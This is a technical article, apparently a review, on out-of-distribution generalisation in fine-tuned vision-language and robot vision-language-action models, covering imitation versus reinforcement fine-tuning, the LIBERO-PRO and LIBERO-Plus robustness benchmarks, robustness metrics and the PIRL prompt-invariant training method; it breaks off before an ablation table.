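# Out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned multimodal models: domain randomisation, adversarial training and curricula

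## Fine-tuning multimodal models and the meaning of "out of distribution"

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working on inputs that differ from its training data. It is a particular problem for multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, usually images and text, and in robotics also movements. Developers first train such a model on very large collections of images and text, then fine-tune it, giving it a much smaller round of training for a particular job, such as answering questions about photographs or clearing a table. The fine-tuned model often does well under the conditions of that training but fails when someone rewords the request, changes the lighting or moves the objects. Three kinds of remedy recur in the literature: domain randomisation, adversarial training and curriculum learning. All three change the conditions under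 which the model trains.

Most of the research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are VLMs adapted to output robot actions. Image generators, which produce pictures from text, raise some of the same problems when developers tune them on learned scores of image quality.

### From an image to words and movements

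Most recent VLMs have three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A VLM might receive a photograph of a kitchen counter and the question "What is next to the sink?" The visual encoder cuts the photograph into small patches and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch looks like. The projector, a small neural network, maps these embeddings into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model's input is a single sequence containing the mapped embeddings and the question's tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, emits one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

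A VLA can keep this machinery and use some of the tokens to represent robot actions. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with about 7 billion parameters, takes one camera image and an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". It outputs an action as seven numbers, which specify how far to shift and rotate the gripper and whether to open or close it. The developers split the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. The bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, which limits the actions the model can express, because a step larger than nearly all the demonstrated steps has no token of its own.

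The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Unlike a VLM that answers a question wrongly, a VLA that misses the carrot by two centimetres also changes its own next input.

Newer VLAs often drop the action tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA with a small output network that produces continuous numbers. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), many current designs use a VLM, usually with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and add diffusion or flow matching to turn random noise into a movement. OpenVLA is an older design, but its weights and training code are public, and it remains a common test model for fine-tuning research.

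### Imitation, reward and preference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ holds pairs of an input $x$ (an image with a question or instruction) and a desired output $y$. Training minimises the loss that Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, which for a training set of $N$ pairs is the average

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log p_{i,t},$$

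where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the $i$-th desired output and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct $t$-th token of that output, after the input and the correct earlier tokens. The model with parameters $\theta$ is written $\pi_\theta$ below. For OpenVLA, $y$ is the string of action tokens from a recorded demonstration. The developers used 970,000 demonstrations and went through them 27 times, where one or two passes are typical for language models. Performance on real robots kept rising until the model predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. Nothing in the loss refers to whether the carrot ends up on the plate.

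Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning scores the outcome instead. The model produces its own output $y$, a reward $r(x,y)$ rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Where a fixed rule computes the reward (does the answer match the key?), it is a verifiable reward. Otherwise it may come from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. The usual loss is

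$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Trainers compute the penalty on training inputs, so it does not directly limit how far behaviour drifts on inputs outside the training set.

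PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a critic alongside the model to predict how much reward the model can expect from the current situation. An action that leads to more reward than the critic predicted has a positive advantage, and PPO makes it more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its previous value (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

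GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic. The model attempts the same prompt $G$ times, and the advantage of attempt $k$ is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A^k = \frac{r_k - \mu_G}{s_G},$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $\mu_G$ and $s_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards.

Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes no learning signal. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard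 deviation has the side effect of boosting the signal from questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on stored pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. The loss compares both probabilities with those of a reference model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as an implicit form of the KL constraint. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well it generalises out of distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward.

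### Out of which distribution?

A distribution here is a range of situations and how often each occurs. $P$ is the distribution of the training data, and $Q$ is the distribution of the situations in which people use the model. *Contextures* (2025) defines the problem of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation as whether a model trained on one distribution still performs well on another. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on $P$.

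It is easy to misjudge what counts as OOD for a model trained in several stages. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an input as OOD relative to a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a robot might be told to "put zucchini on plate". The web images and text used to pre-train its VLM almost certainly include zucchini, but the robot demonstrations used for fine-tuning may not. If they don't, the instruction is in-distribution for pre-training but OOD for fine-tuning, and the model may well recognise a zucchini without having practised gripping one.

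Wang and colleagues add that pre-training data is often only partly observable. For example, OpenVLA's robot data is public, but its two visual encoders and language model came without details of their training data, so outsiders cannot show that a given test image was absent from it. Researchers can usually support only the narrower claim that a test is OOD relative to the fine-tuning set.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give an example of a properly stated OOD claim in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* In simulation, they fine-tuned OpenVLA to put an object on a receptacle. Each training episode used one of 16 objects, one of 16 table surfaces, and a single sentence template, "put [object] on [receptacle]", with the object and a yellow plate at random positions inside a rectangle. Each OOD test differs from these conditions in a stated way, such as using five other table surfaces,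 nine other objects, sixteen other phrasings, or positions in a frame around the rectangle. The table surface test would be in-distribution for a model trained on those five surfaces.

### Appearance, meaning and execution

Liu and colleagues group their tests under vision, semantics and execution, and this grouping is useful well beyond their benchmark. Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot has fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. A carrot lies near a white plate on a grey counter, and the instruction is always "put carrot on plate".

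Replacing the grey counter with dark wood, or cooking under a yellow lamp, is a change of appearance because the image changes but the correct movement stays the same. In the simulated tests, a model that had imitated 16,000 demonstrations succeeded in 78.1% of episodes under training conditions and in 71.9% on unseen tables. A strong, constantly shifting texture over the whole image reduced its success rate to 50.5%.

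Next the owner says "set the carrot on the plate", or lays out a zucchini and asks for that. These are semantic changes, which require the model to connect new words or a new object to the task. Success falls to 67.2% with new phrasings and to 45.3% with unseen objects.

In a change of execution, the words and objects are familiar, but the demonstrated motion no longer fits. For example, the carrot may lie at the far edge of the counter, where it never lay in the demonstrations, or a child may nudge it after the arm has started to move. Success fell to 56.8% with new positions, and to 28.6% when the simulator moved the object partway through the episode. All of these figures come from one simulated task, and they do not rank the categories by difficulty, since strong visual noise did more damage than new wording.

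These categories can also overlap. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives exact criteria. A change is visual if it alters the distribution of initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. In the paper's running example, which also uses a carrot and a plate, swapping the carrot for a zucchini meets all three criteria because it changes the object's appearance, its name in the instruction and how an expert would grip it. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioural, while using a heavier carrot that looks the same is behavioural only. Liu and colleagues classify unseen objects as semantic only, so two papers can both report "semantic generalisation" but measure rather different things.

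Gao and colleagues checked whether models that cope well with one kind of change also cope well with others. The average correlation was 0.84 within the visual category, −0.07 within the semantic category and 0.02 across categories. These correlations deserve little weight because the main experiment compared only three models, but they suggest that the semantic category groups together separate skills, such as handling a paraphrase and picking out an object by its colour.

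A VLM that only answers questions makes no movements, so the execution category does not apply to it. Research on image recognition uses the terms covariate shift for a change in how the inputs look and semantic shift for new categories or concepts. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for VLMs, attributes OOD data mostly to these two shifts.

### Test accuracy, forgetting and attack

Ordinary test accuracy comes from held-out examples of the training distribution. Write $\hat{R}_P$ for a model's average error on its training examples, $R_P$ for its expected error on fresh examples from the same distribution, and $R_Q$ for its expected error in use. Then

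$$R_Q - \hat{R}_P = (R_P - \hat{R}_P) + (R_Q - R_P).$$

A standard test set estimates $R_P$ and so gives the first bracket. The second bracket is the extra term that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies with deployment under a shifted distribution. A larger test set from $P$ does not help measure this term.

The two errors can even move in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to classify photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. One run used only examples that the model had got wrong in all eight attempts. Accuracy on the ordinary test, new photographs from the same categories, rose from 78.26% to 85.34%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, fell from 57.32% to 43.25%.

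The model did better on the renditions before fine-tuning, so this is also a case of forgetting. Forgetting is a drop in performance on the same test after training, while OOD generalisation concerns how well the same model does on $Q$ compared with $P$. For example, a robot that could never grip a zucchini fails out of distribution without having forgotten anything.

RT-2-X, a closed VLA, was trained on robot data and web data together to preserve its earlier knowledge. In the WidowX robot tests that *OpenVLA* reports, it beat OpenVLA only in the category covering unfamiliar objects, instructions and concepts. RT-2-X also had about eight times as many parameters and more web pre-training, so the mixed training is only one possible reason for its advantage.

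Robustness to deliberate attack is a separate problem. An attacker searches for inputs on which a particular model fails, so the test conditions depend on the model, whereas nobody chose a dark wooden counter to defeat the robot. The word "adversarial" can mislead here. ImageNet-A, another of the test sets that Lu and colleagues use, consists of "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that are hard for image classifiers. A low score on it is an OOD failure and gives little evidence about security. Methods for the two problems do overlap, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists adversarial training among the established ways of improving OOD generalisation.

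### Choosing the training conditions

If models fail because $Q$ differs from $P$, one response is to change $P$. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes how to choose $P$ for agents in simulated environments. The designer leaves some features open, such as the positions of obstacles, and a rule decides which settings the agent trains on.

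Domain randomisation draws the settings at random and optimises average performance, so the kitchen robot would practise with random counters, lamps and carrot positions. Adversarial training concentrates on the permitted settings that the current model handles worst, perhaps those with the carrot at the far edge of the counter. Curriculum learning changes the settings as the model improves, for example by starting with the carrot beside the plate and gradually moving it further away.

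Wang and colleagues object that a method limited to a set of variations fixed in advance cannot cover open-ended use. If the designer never thought of varying the carrot's weight, none of the three rules will vary it. They are right that such a method cannot guarantee success outside the set, but a model can still succeed there. The simulated robot trained on 16 tables had a 71.9% success rate on other tables.

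## How performance on unseen conditions is measured

Most VLA developers report scores on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm does household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The usual test has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. *NF-VLA* (2026) follows a protocol in which the model attempts every task once from each of 50 supplied starting states, for a total of 2,000 episodes. Scores are now close to 100%. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages from 94.4% to 98.9%, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0%.

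### Passing the test from memory

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *LIBERO-PRO* that a LIBERO test task normally has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and success condition as the training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and the differences are hard to see. A LIBERO score therefore gives almost no information about $R_Q - R_P$, the extra error under changed conditions.

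When the bottle of salad dressing stands where it stood in training, a model can pass the test in two ways. It can find the bottle in the image and reach for it, or it can recognise the scene and repeat the movement that went with it in training. To tell which the model is doing, a tester has to change something so that the memorised movement is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on LIBERO by changing the objects and the instruction. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. These demonstrations were qualitative, but the team also measured success as an object was moved farther from its usual place. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, a VLA that generates movements by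 flow matching, fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 did not fall to zero until about 0.4.

### The zeros in LIBERO-PRO

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the original LIBERO tasks in five ways. Testers can alter an object's colour, texture or size; move the objects; reword the instruction; ask for a different object or action; or change the background and lighting. In the main result, models with over 90% success on LIBERO fall to 0.0% on the changed tasks.

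In the averages that Yang and colleagues quote from the official evaluation, OpenVLA's success rate is 0.0% under two of the five changes, moved objects and changed tasks. It succeeds in 93.0% of episodes with altered objects, 97.3% with reworded instructions and 68.0% with changed surroundings. π0 has the same pattern, while π0.5 reaches 20.8% with moved objects but only 0.8% with changed tasks.

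The 97.3% is somewhat suspect, because a model that ignores its instruction will pass any test in which only the wording changes. The "xxx" demonstration suggests that this is happening here. Rewording can measure language understanding only when paired with a test in which the new words call for a different action.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that the changed tasks are possible, which supports treating the zeros as a fair result. Its method first trains the action-producing part of the model on images and movements alone, then adds instructions. The model succeeded in 62% of Spatial episodes with swapped positions and 62% of those with changed tasks, though its average over all four suites was only 27%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the zeros, because the official protocol runs 500 episodes per suite for each kind of change.

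The test is therefore a fair check for replayed movements, which necessarily fail when the target has moved or the instruction names something else. It is a poor measure of how much a model can do, because each attempt counts only as a success or a failure. On the Goal suite with swapped positions, Xu and colleagues found that their model mostly followed the instruction but could fail to avoid obstacles. Such an attempt scores the same as one that reaches for the wrong object.

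The 0.0% results also depend on the fine-tuning data. If the salad dressing is in the same place in every demonstration, a model can fit the data equally well by learning to go to the salad dressing or to go to that place. Liu and colleagues varied the positions in their carrot-and-plate demonstrations, and the OpenVLA model trained to imitate them succeeded more than half the time outside the training range. The two results aren't directly comparable because the simulators and tasks differ, but they suggest that 0.0% isn't a fixed property of OpenVLA.

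### Seven disturbances in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the same 40 tasks in seven ways. They moved the external camera, started the arm in a different pose, rewrote the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced the textures of the room and table, degraded the image with blur or fog, and shifted the target object or added distracting ones. Some of the rewritten instructions use odd wording, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate.

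π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% with a new starting pose. The paper slightly overstates the case when it says that performance drops from 95% to below 30% under modest perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a moved camera and to 37.2% with a new pose. I also doubt that the camera changes are modest, since they include doubling the distance to the scene and moving the camera around it within cones of up to 75°.

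Part of the gap between models comes from their sensors. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view does not change when the tester moves the external camera. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8% in the moved-camera test.

Rewriting the instructions lowered the models' success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, a comparatively small drop. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models weren't using the instructions, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty one. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell significantly only on the Long suite. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues saw on a different set of tests.

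To build LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of LIBERO tasks, removed those that all or a large majority of their models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with new starting poses was 37.2% before this filtering and 31.9% after it. The gap between a model's LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus scores therefore reflects both the disturbances and the removal of easy cases, so a LIBERO-Plus score is not the chance of success under a randomly chosen disturbance.

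According to *ELMO* (2026), the instruction field for a camera or starting-pose test can contain leftover labels from the file name. Unless testers remove these labels, the test changes the wording of the instruction as well as the scene.

### Scores in late 2026

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, a VLA they built on a 4-billion-parameter VLM and trained on LIBERO. It solved 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants (80.03%) without extra training. OpenVLA-OFT solves 69.6%, although its LIBERO score is slightly higher (97.1% against 96.75%). *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5%, also without extra training.

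ABot-M0's 80.03% is an average over all variants, so categories of disturbance with more variants count for more. The unweighted mean of its seven category scores is 81.2%. The model attempts each variant once, so the score doesn't measure whether it would succeed again on the same variant.

The table compares ABot-M0 and OpenVLA-OFT with three other 2026 models: Leap-VLA, the model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026), and JAM. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built JAM on a 2-billion-parameter VLM. None of the five models was trained on LIBERO-Plus data. JAM's figures come from a fixed sample of 1,506 variants.

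| Success (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | Leap-VLA | PLaW-VLA | ABot-M0 | JAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 77.2 | 41.5 | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| Robot starting pose | 31.9 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Instruction | 79.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 83.9 | 71.7 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 53.5 | 93.1 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Background | 93.3 | 55.6 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 81.7 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 82.6 | 55.2 | 90.2 | 94.2 |
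| Object layout | 74.2 | 67.7 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| All variants | 69.6 | 69.2 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 81.1 |

The starting pose is the hardest disturbance for three of the five models, and none of them exceeds 73.5% on it. *MachEmbodied-U0* also identifies starting poses and camera viewpoints as its model's weak points. This may be because a new starting pose changes how the arm has to move, whereas new lighting changes only how the scene looks. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions the arm can reach.

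Leap-VLA and PLaW-VLA are exceptions. Leap-VLA does worst under new lighting, which has little effect on most of the other models, and PLaW-VLA does worst with a moved camera. Scores have also improved since 2025, when the best scores among the models that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training were 46.2% for starting poses and 65.1% for cameras.

### Three measures that can disagree

Let $S_P$ be a model's success rate under training conditions and $S_Q$ its success rate under changed conditions. Absolute OOD success is simply $S_Q$. The relative drop is the share of its original success that the model loses:

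$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{S_P - S_Q}{S_P}.$$

Effective robustness compares the model with what its in-distribution success would lead us to expect:

$$\text{effective robustness} = S_Q - \beta(S_P).$$

Here $\beta(S_P)$ is the OOD success of an ordinary model whose in-distribution success is $S_P$. Effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) estimates $\beta$ by fitting a curve to models trained without robustness techniques. A model has positive effective robustness if its OOD success is above the curve.

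Take two hypothetical robot models, A and B. Suppose that ordinary models with 95% in-distribution success achieve 60% out of distribution, and those with 80% achieve 48%.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution success | 95% | 80% | A |
| Absolute OOD success | 66% | 60% | A |
| Relative drop | 30.5% | 25.0% | B |
| OOD success predicted by $\beta$ | 60% | 48% | |
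| Effective robustness | +6 points | +12 points | B |

A is the better choice for someone who needs a robot for the changed conditions, because it succeeds more often there. A small relative drop is not useful by itself, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time everywhere has a drop of zero. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether B's training method had an effect beyond ordinary improvement.

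Success rate and relative drop can rank the same two models differently. Under image noise, π0 succeeds more often than its variant π0-fast (79.4% against 75.8%), but its success rate has the larger relative drop (15.7% against 11.3%), because it started from 94.2% and π0-fast from 85.5%.

Effective robustness also depends heavily on the baseline. If ordinary models with 95% in-distribution success achieved only 51% out of distribution, A's effective robustness would be +15 points and A would beat B on this measure as well. LIBERO is poorly suited to estimating such a baseline because most recent models score within a few points of each other, and these small differences can be a poor guide to out-of-distribution performance. Yu and colleagues tested FastWAM and ImageWAM, two robot models built on video and image generators. FastWAM scored higher than ImageWAM on LIBERO (97.0% to 92.9%) but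 lower on their LIBERO-Plus sample (55.3% to 65.3%).

### When the test conditions enter training

Fei and colleagues also built a training set of more than 20,000 successful trajectories with variations like those in their benchmark. They kept the exact training conditions different from the test conditions, for example by using new textures and camera angles 5° away from the test angles. Fine-tuning on this set raised the overall score of an OpenVLA-OFT model from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with moved cameras from 55.6% to 92.8%.

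This improvement is useful for anyone whose camera might move. But $P$ now includes moved cameras, and a test angle 5° from a training angle is close to in-distribution. The 92.8% shows that the model learned to handle a kind of change it was trained on, and is weak evidence about how it would handle changes that nobody anticipated. Yang and colleagues therefore mark this model as not comparable with those that never trained on LIBERO-Plus data.

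The training set contained no new starting poses, so the benchmark's starting-pose tests remained OOD relative to the added data. Success on them rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The overall gain of 11.6 points combines this modest transfer with a much larger gain on cameras, so a single average is hard to interpret once training has covered some of the disturbances.

A benchmark can influence a model through model selection, even if it supplies no training data. For FastWAM and ImageWAM, Yu and colleagues compared five variants of their training method on the same LIBERO-Plus sample and carried the best one forward for each. The highest of several scores tends to overstate how well the chosen variant would perform on new disturbances. Keeping at least one kind of disturbance out of both training and model selection until the final test avoids this bias.

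## Why a reward function can be satisfied without learning the task

The robot arm that reached for a missing bottle in the LIBERO-PRO tests had learned to match its demonstrations without learning to look for the bottle. Reinforcement learning scores the outcome instead, but a model can still earn full reward throughout training without learning the task its designers intended.

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about VLMs trained with verifiable rewards. It focuses on the prompt template, the standard wording around each question that specifies how the model should present its answer.

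### Equal rewards for different policies

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a VLM to count objects in photographs, and every training prompt ends by asking for the answer in a box. A fixed rule reads the contents of the box and gives a reward of 1 if they match the key and 0 otherwise. The argument has four premises:

1. The trainer computes the reward only on the training prompts.
2. Several policies, meaning ways of responding to prompts, earn the same reward on those prompts.
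3. These policies respond differently to other prompts.
4. Nothing in the objective selects the policy that also works on the other prompts.

It follows that a perfect training reward does not show which policy the model has learned.

For example, policy A counts the objects and presents the answer in whatever format the prompt requests. Policy B counts them and always puts the answer in a box. Policy C counts them only when the prompt ends with the usual request for a boxed answer, and otherwise guesses a typical number for that kind of object. All three earn a reward of 1 on every training prompt. If a user asks for the answer between two tags instead, A puts the right number between the tags, B puts the right number in a box, and C often gives the wrong number.

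Tang and colleagues prove the point formally for policies like A and B. They assume that the test includes a format that never occurred in training, and that the checking rule for this format rejects answers in any of the training formats. If this format makes up a share $m$ of the test prompts, and $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, then

$$\text{average test reward of A} - \text{average test reward of B} \;\geq\; m\,\Delta_R.$$

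If 30% of test prompts ask for tags and the reward is 0 or 1, policy A has an average test reward of 1.0 and policy B has 0.7. The paper calls this non-identifiability because the training reward does not show which policy the model has.

The theorem is narrower than the general argument because policy B never miscounts. A second proposition covers policies like C, which give wrong answers. It starts from the premise that real inputs vary continuously, so a finite training set covers a negligible part of them. Any rule that agrees with the correct one on the training set earns the same reward, and infinitely many such rules are wrong on a sizeable share of other inputs. This is hard to dispute, but it applies to nearly all machine learning. The SFT loss is also an average over training inputs, so rules that agree on those inputs also have the same loss.

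Neither result predicts that training will produce a bad policy. Tang and colleagues state that policy A is also optimal in training, and that they make no claim about which policy a particular algorithm will find.

### What might select the right policy anyway

The first three premises are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. The reward does not distinguish A from B, but other parts of the training process might.

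Pre-training is the most plausible candidate. RL fine-tuning gradually changes a model that can already follow many kinds of instruction. If a VLM already puts answers between tags when asked, training it only on prompts that ask for boxes would not obviously remove that ability. Some evidence suggests that RL draws heavily on existing abilities. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 64.7% to 73.5%. But when Tang and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the original model scored 77.0% and the GRPO model 75.7%. GRPO seems to have made right answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve more questions.

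The KL penalty doesn't directly break the tie between A and B. Trainers compute it on the training prompts, where the two policies respond identically, so both incur the same penalty. The penalty could still help indirectly, because a model whose weights have moved less may also have changed less on other prompts. The experiments below can't test this, because both research teams set the penalty's coefficient to zero.

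A third possibility is that training tends to settle on simple policies, which may help or hurt depending on which policy is simplest. Always writing a box is simpler than reading an instruction and complying with it. Tang and colleagues show that if training chose the least complex of the tied policies, any shortcut simpler than the intended rule would be chosen over it. However, simplicity for a pre-trained model may differ from simplicity in the abstract. If the model already complies with formatting instructions, it needs no new learning to continue, whereas policy B requires it to unlearn something.

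None of these influences guarantees a good outcome, so how often models learn a policy like A is an empirical question.

### When the template changes

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with GRPO. They trained separate versions on school mathematics and science questions, medical images and documents. Each version trained for ten rounds of 200 prompts, with 16 attempts per prompt in the school-question runs. They then tested the models with the training template and with templates drawn from a pool of up to 15 that preserve the question's meaning.

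The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the training template and with changed templates. MathVista contains mathematical questions about images, and PathVQA contains questions about pathology images. The last column shows the average change across all seven test sets in the study.

| Accuracy (%) | MathVista | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.4 → 69.6 | 43.0 → 42.4 | 64.7 → 66.3 | 0.0 |
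| GRPO, one template | 70.1 → 65.7 | 48.1 → 41.4 | 73.5 → 71.2 | −2.9 |
| GRPO, five templates | 70.0 → 69.3 | 45.8 → 43.2 | 71.0 → 69.7 | −1.1 |
| PIRL | 68.6 → 68.9 | 49.3 → 48.5 | 72.6 → 73.4 | −0.1 |

Changing the templates barely affected the original model's scores, but the model trained with GRPO on one template lost 4.4 points on MathVista and 6.7 on PathVQA. With the changed templates, it scored below the original model on both tests, but on VQA-RAD it kept more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

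These losses are far smaller than the theorem allows. A model that behaved like policy B could score zero on every template with an unfamiliar answer format. The trained model kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that pre-training does much to determine which of the equally rewarded policies the model learns. The loss was smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaging about 1.3 points after GRPO on one template. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from wrong answers and how much from correct answers presented badly, because accuracy alone does not separate the two.

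The simplest remedy, shown in the five-template row, uses ordinary GRPO with the same binary reward but presents each question in one of five templates. This removes some of the ties, since a policy that fails on any of the five loses reward in training. It reduced the average loss from 2.9 points to 1.1, but accuracy on the two medical tests in the table was slightly lower when the training template was used.

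### One score for two kinds of failure

Tang and colleagues say the binary reward causes another problem, which they call reward entanglement. The checking rule gives 1 only if an answer is correct and in the required box. It gives 0 to a wrong answer in the box and to any answer outside it, right or wrong. GRPO computes advantages from these rewards, so it discourages all three cases equally.

Let $p_f$ be the probability that an attempt has the required format and $p_c$ the probability that its content is correct, and assume that the two are independent. Some of the variance in the reward arises because some attempts have the right format and others do not. The rest arises among attempts with the same format outcome, and so reflects correctness. The share that reflects correctness is

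$$\Phi = \frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct but only a fifth have the right format, so $p_c = 0.5$ and $p_f = 0.2$. Then $\Phi = 0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. In a group of 16 attempts, an average of 8 would contain the right answer, but only 1.6 would also have the right format. The other 6.4 would receive the same zero as the wrong answers, and GRPO would make them less likely. If every attempt has the right format, $p_f = 1$ and $\Phi = 0.5/0.5 = 1$, so all variation in reward reflects correctness.

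In the formula, the entanglement nearly disappears once the model has learned the training format, because $p_f$ is then close to 1. The entanglement could distort what the model learns early in training, but it does not by itself explain why a fully trained model fails with new templates. The paper acknowledges that $\Phi$ is only a proxy for the effect on learning, because it measures variation in the reward and not in the resulting updates to the model.

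### What PIRL adds

Tang and colleagues propose Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. PIRL keeps the five templates and adds two main components.

The first addition is a three-level ("trinary") reward. A correct answer in the required format earns +1, a wrong answer in that format earns 0, and an answer that the rule cannot extract earns −1. PIRL also adds a semantic score, weighted by 0.01, from a separate language model that rates how well the response supports the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A right answer outside the box might therefore earn −0.99 and a wrong one −1.

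This separates wrong answers from formatting failures but does little to separate format from content. A right answer in the wrong place earns nearly a full point less than a wrong answer in the right place, and only the small semantic score distinguishes it from a wrong answer in the wrong place. However, PIRL standardises the two parts of the reward separately before combining them, so the semantic score can have more influence than its weight of 0.01 suggests.

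The other addition is an adversary that works on the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Rewriting an instruction in words requires someone, or some program, to think of alternatives. PIRL instead adds a small disturbance directly to the embeddings of the formatting instruction and leaves the image and question alone. It works as follows:

1. Start with no disturbance, and let the model attempt the prompt four times.
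2. Use the rewards to estimate which change to the instruction's embeddings would lower the expected reward.
3. Move the embeddings a small step in that direction. If the total disturbance exceeds 10% of the typical size of the instruction's embeddings, shrink it back to that limit.
4. Repeat until there have been four steps, then train the model on its attempts at the disturbed prompt.

A KL penalty also discourages the model from predicting different tokens for the disturbed prompt and the original one. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one compares the same model's predictions on two prompts. PIRL refreshes the disturbances once every four training updates, which makes training about 25% slower than plain GRPO.

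A perturbed embedding may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the method assumes that a model robust to these artificial perturbations will also be robust to real rewordings. Stability across prompts also does not guarantee correctness, because a model that answers "3" to every counting question is perfectly stable.

PIRL had the smallest average loss of the three trained versions, but the experiments do not show that either addition was necessary. The paper's ablation, which removes components to see which ones matter, averages the three tests of school and olympiad questions:

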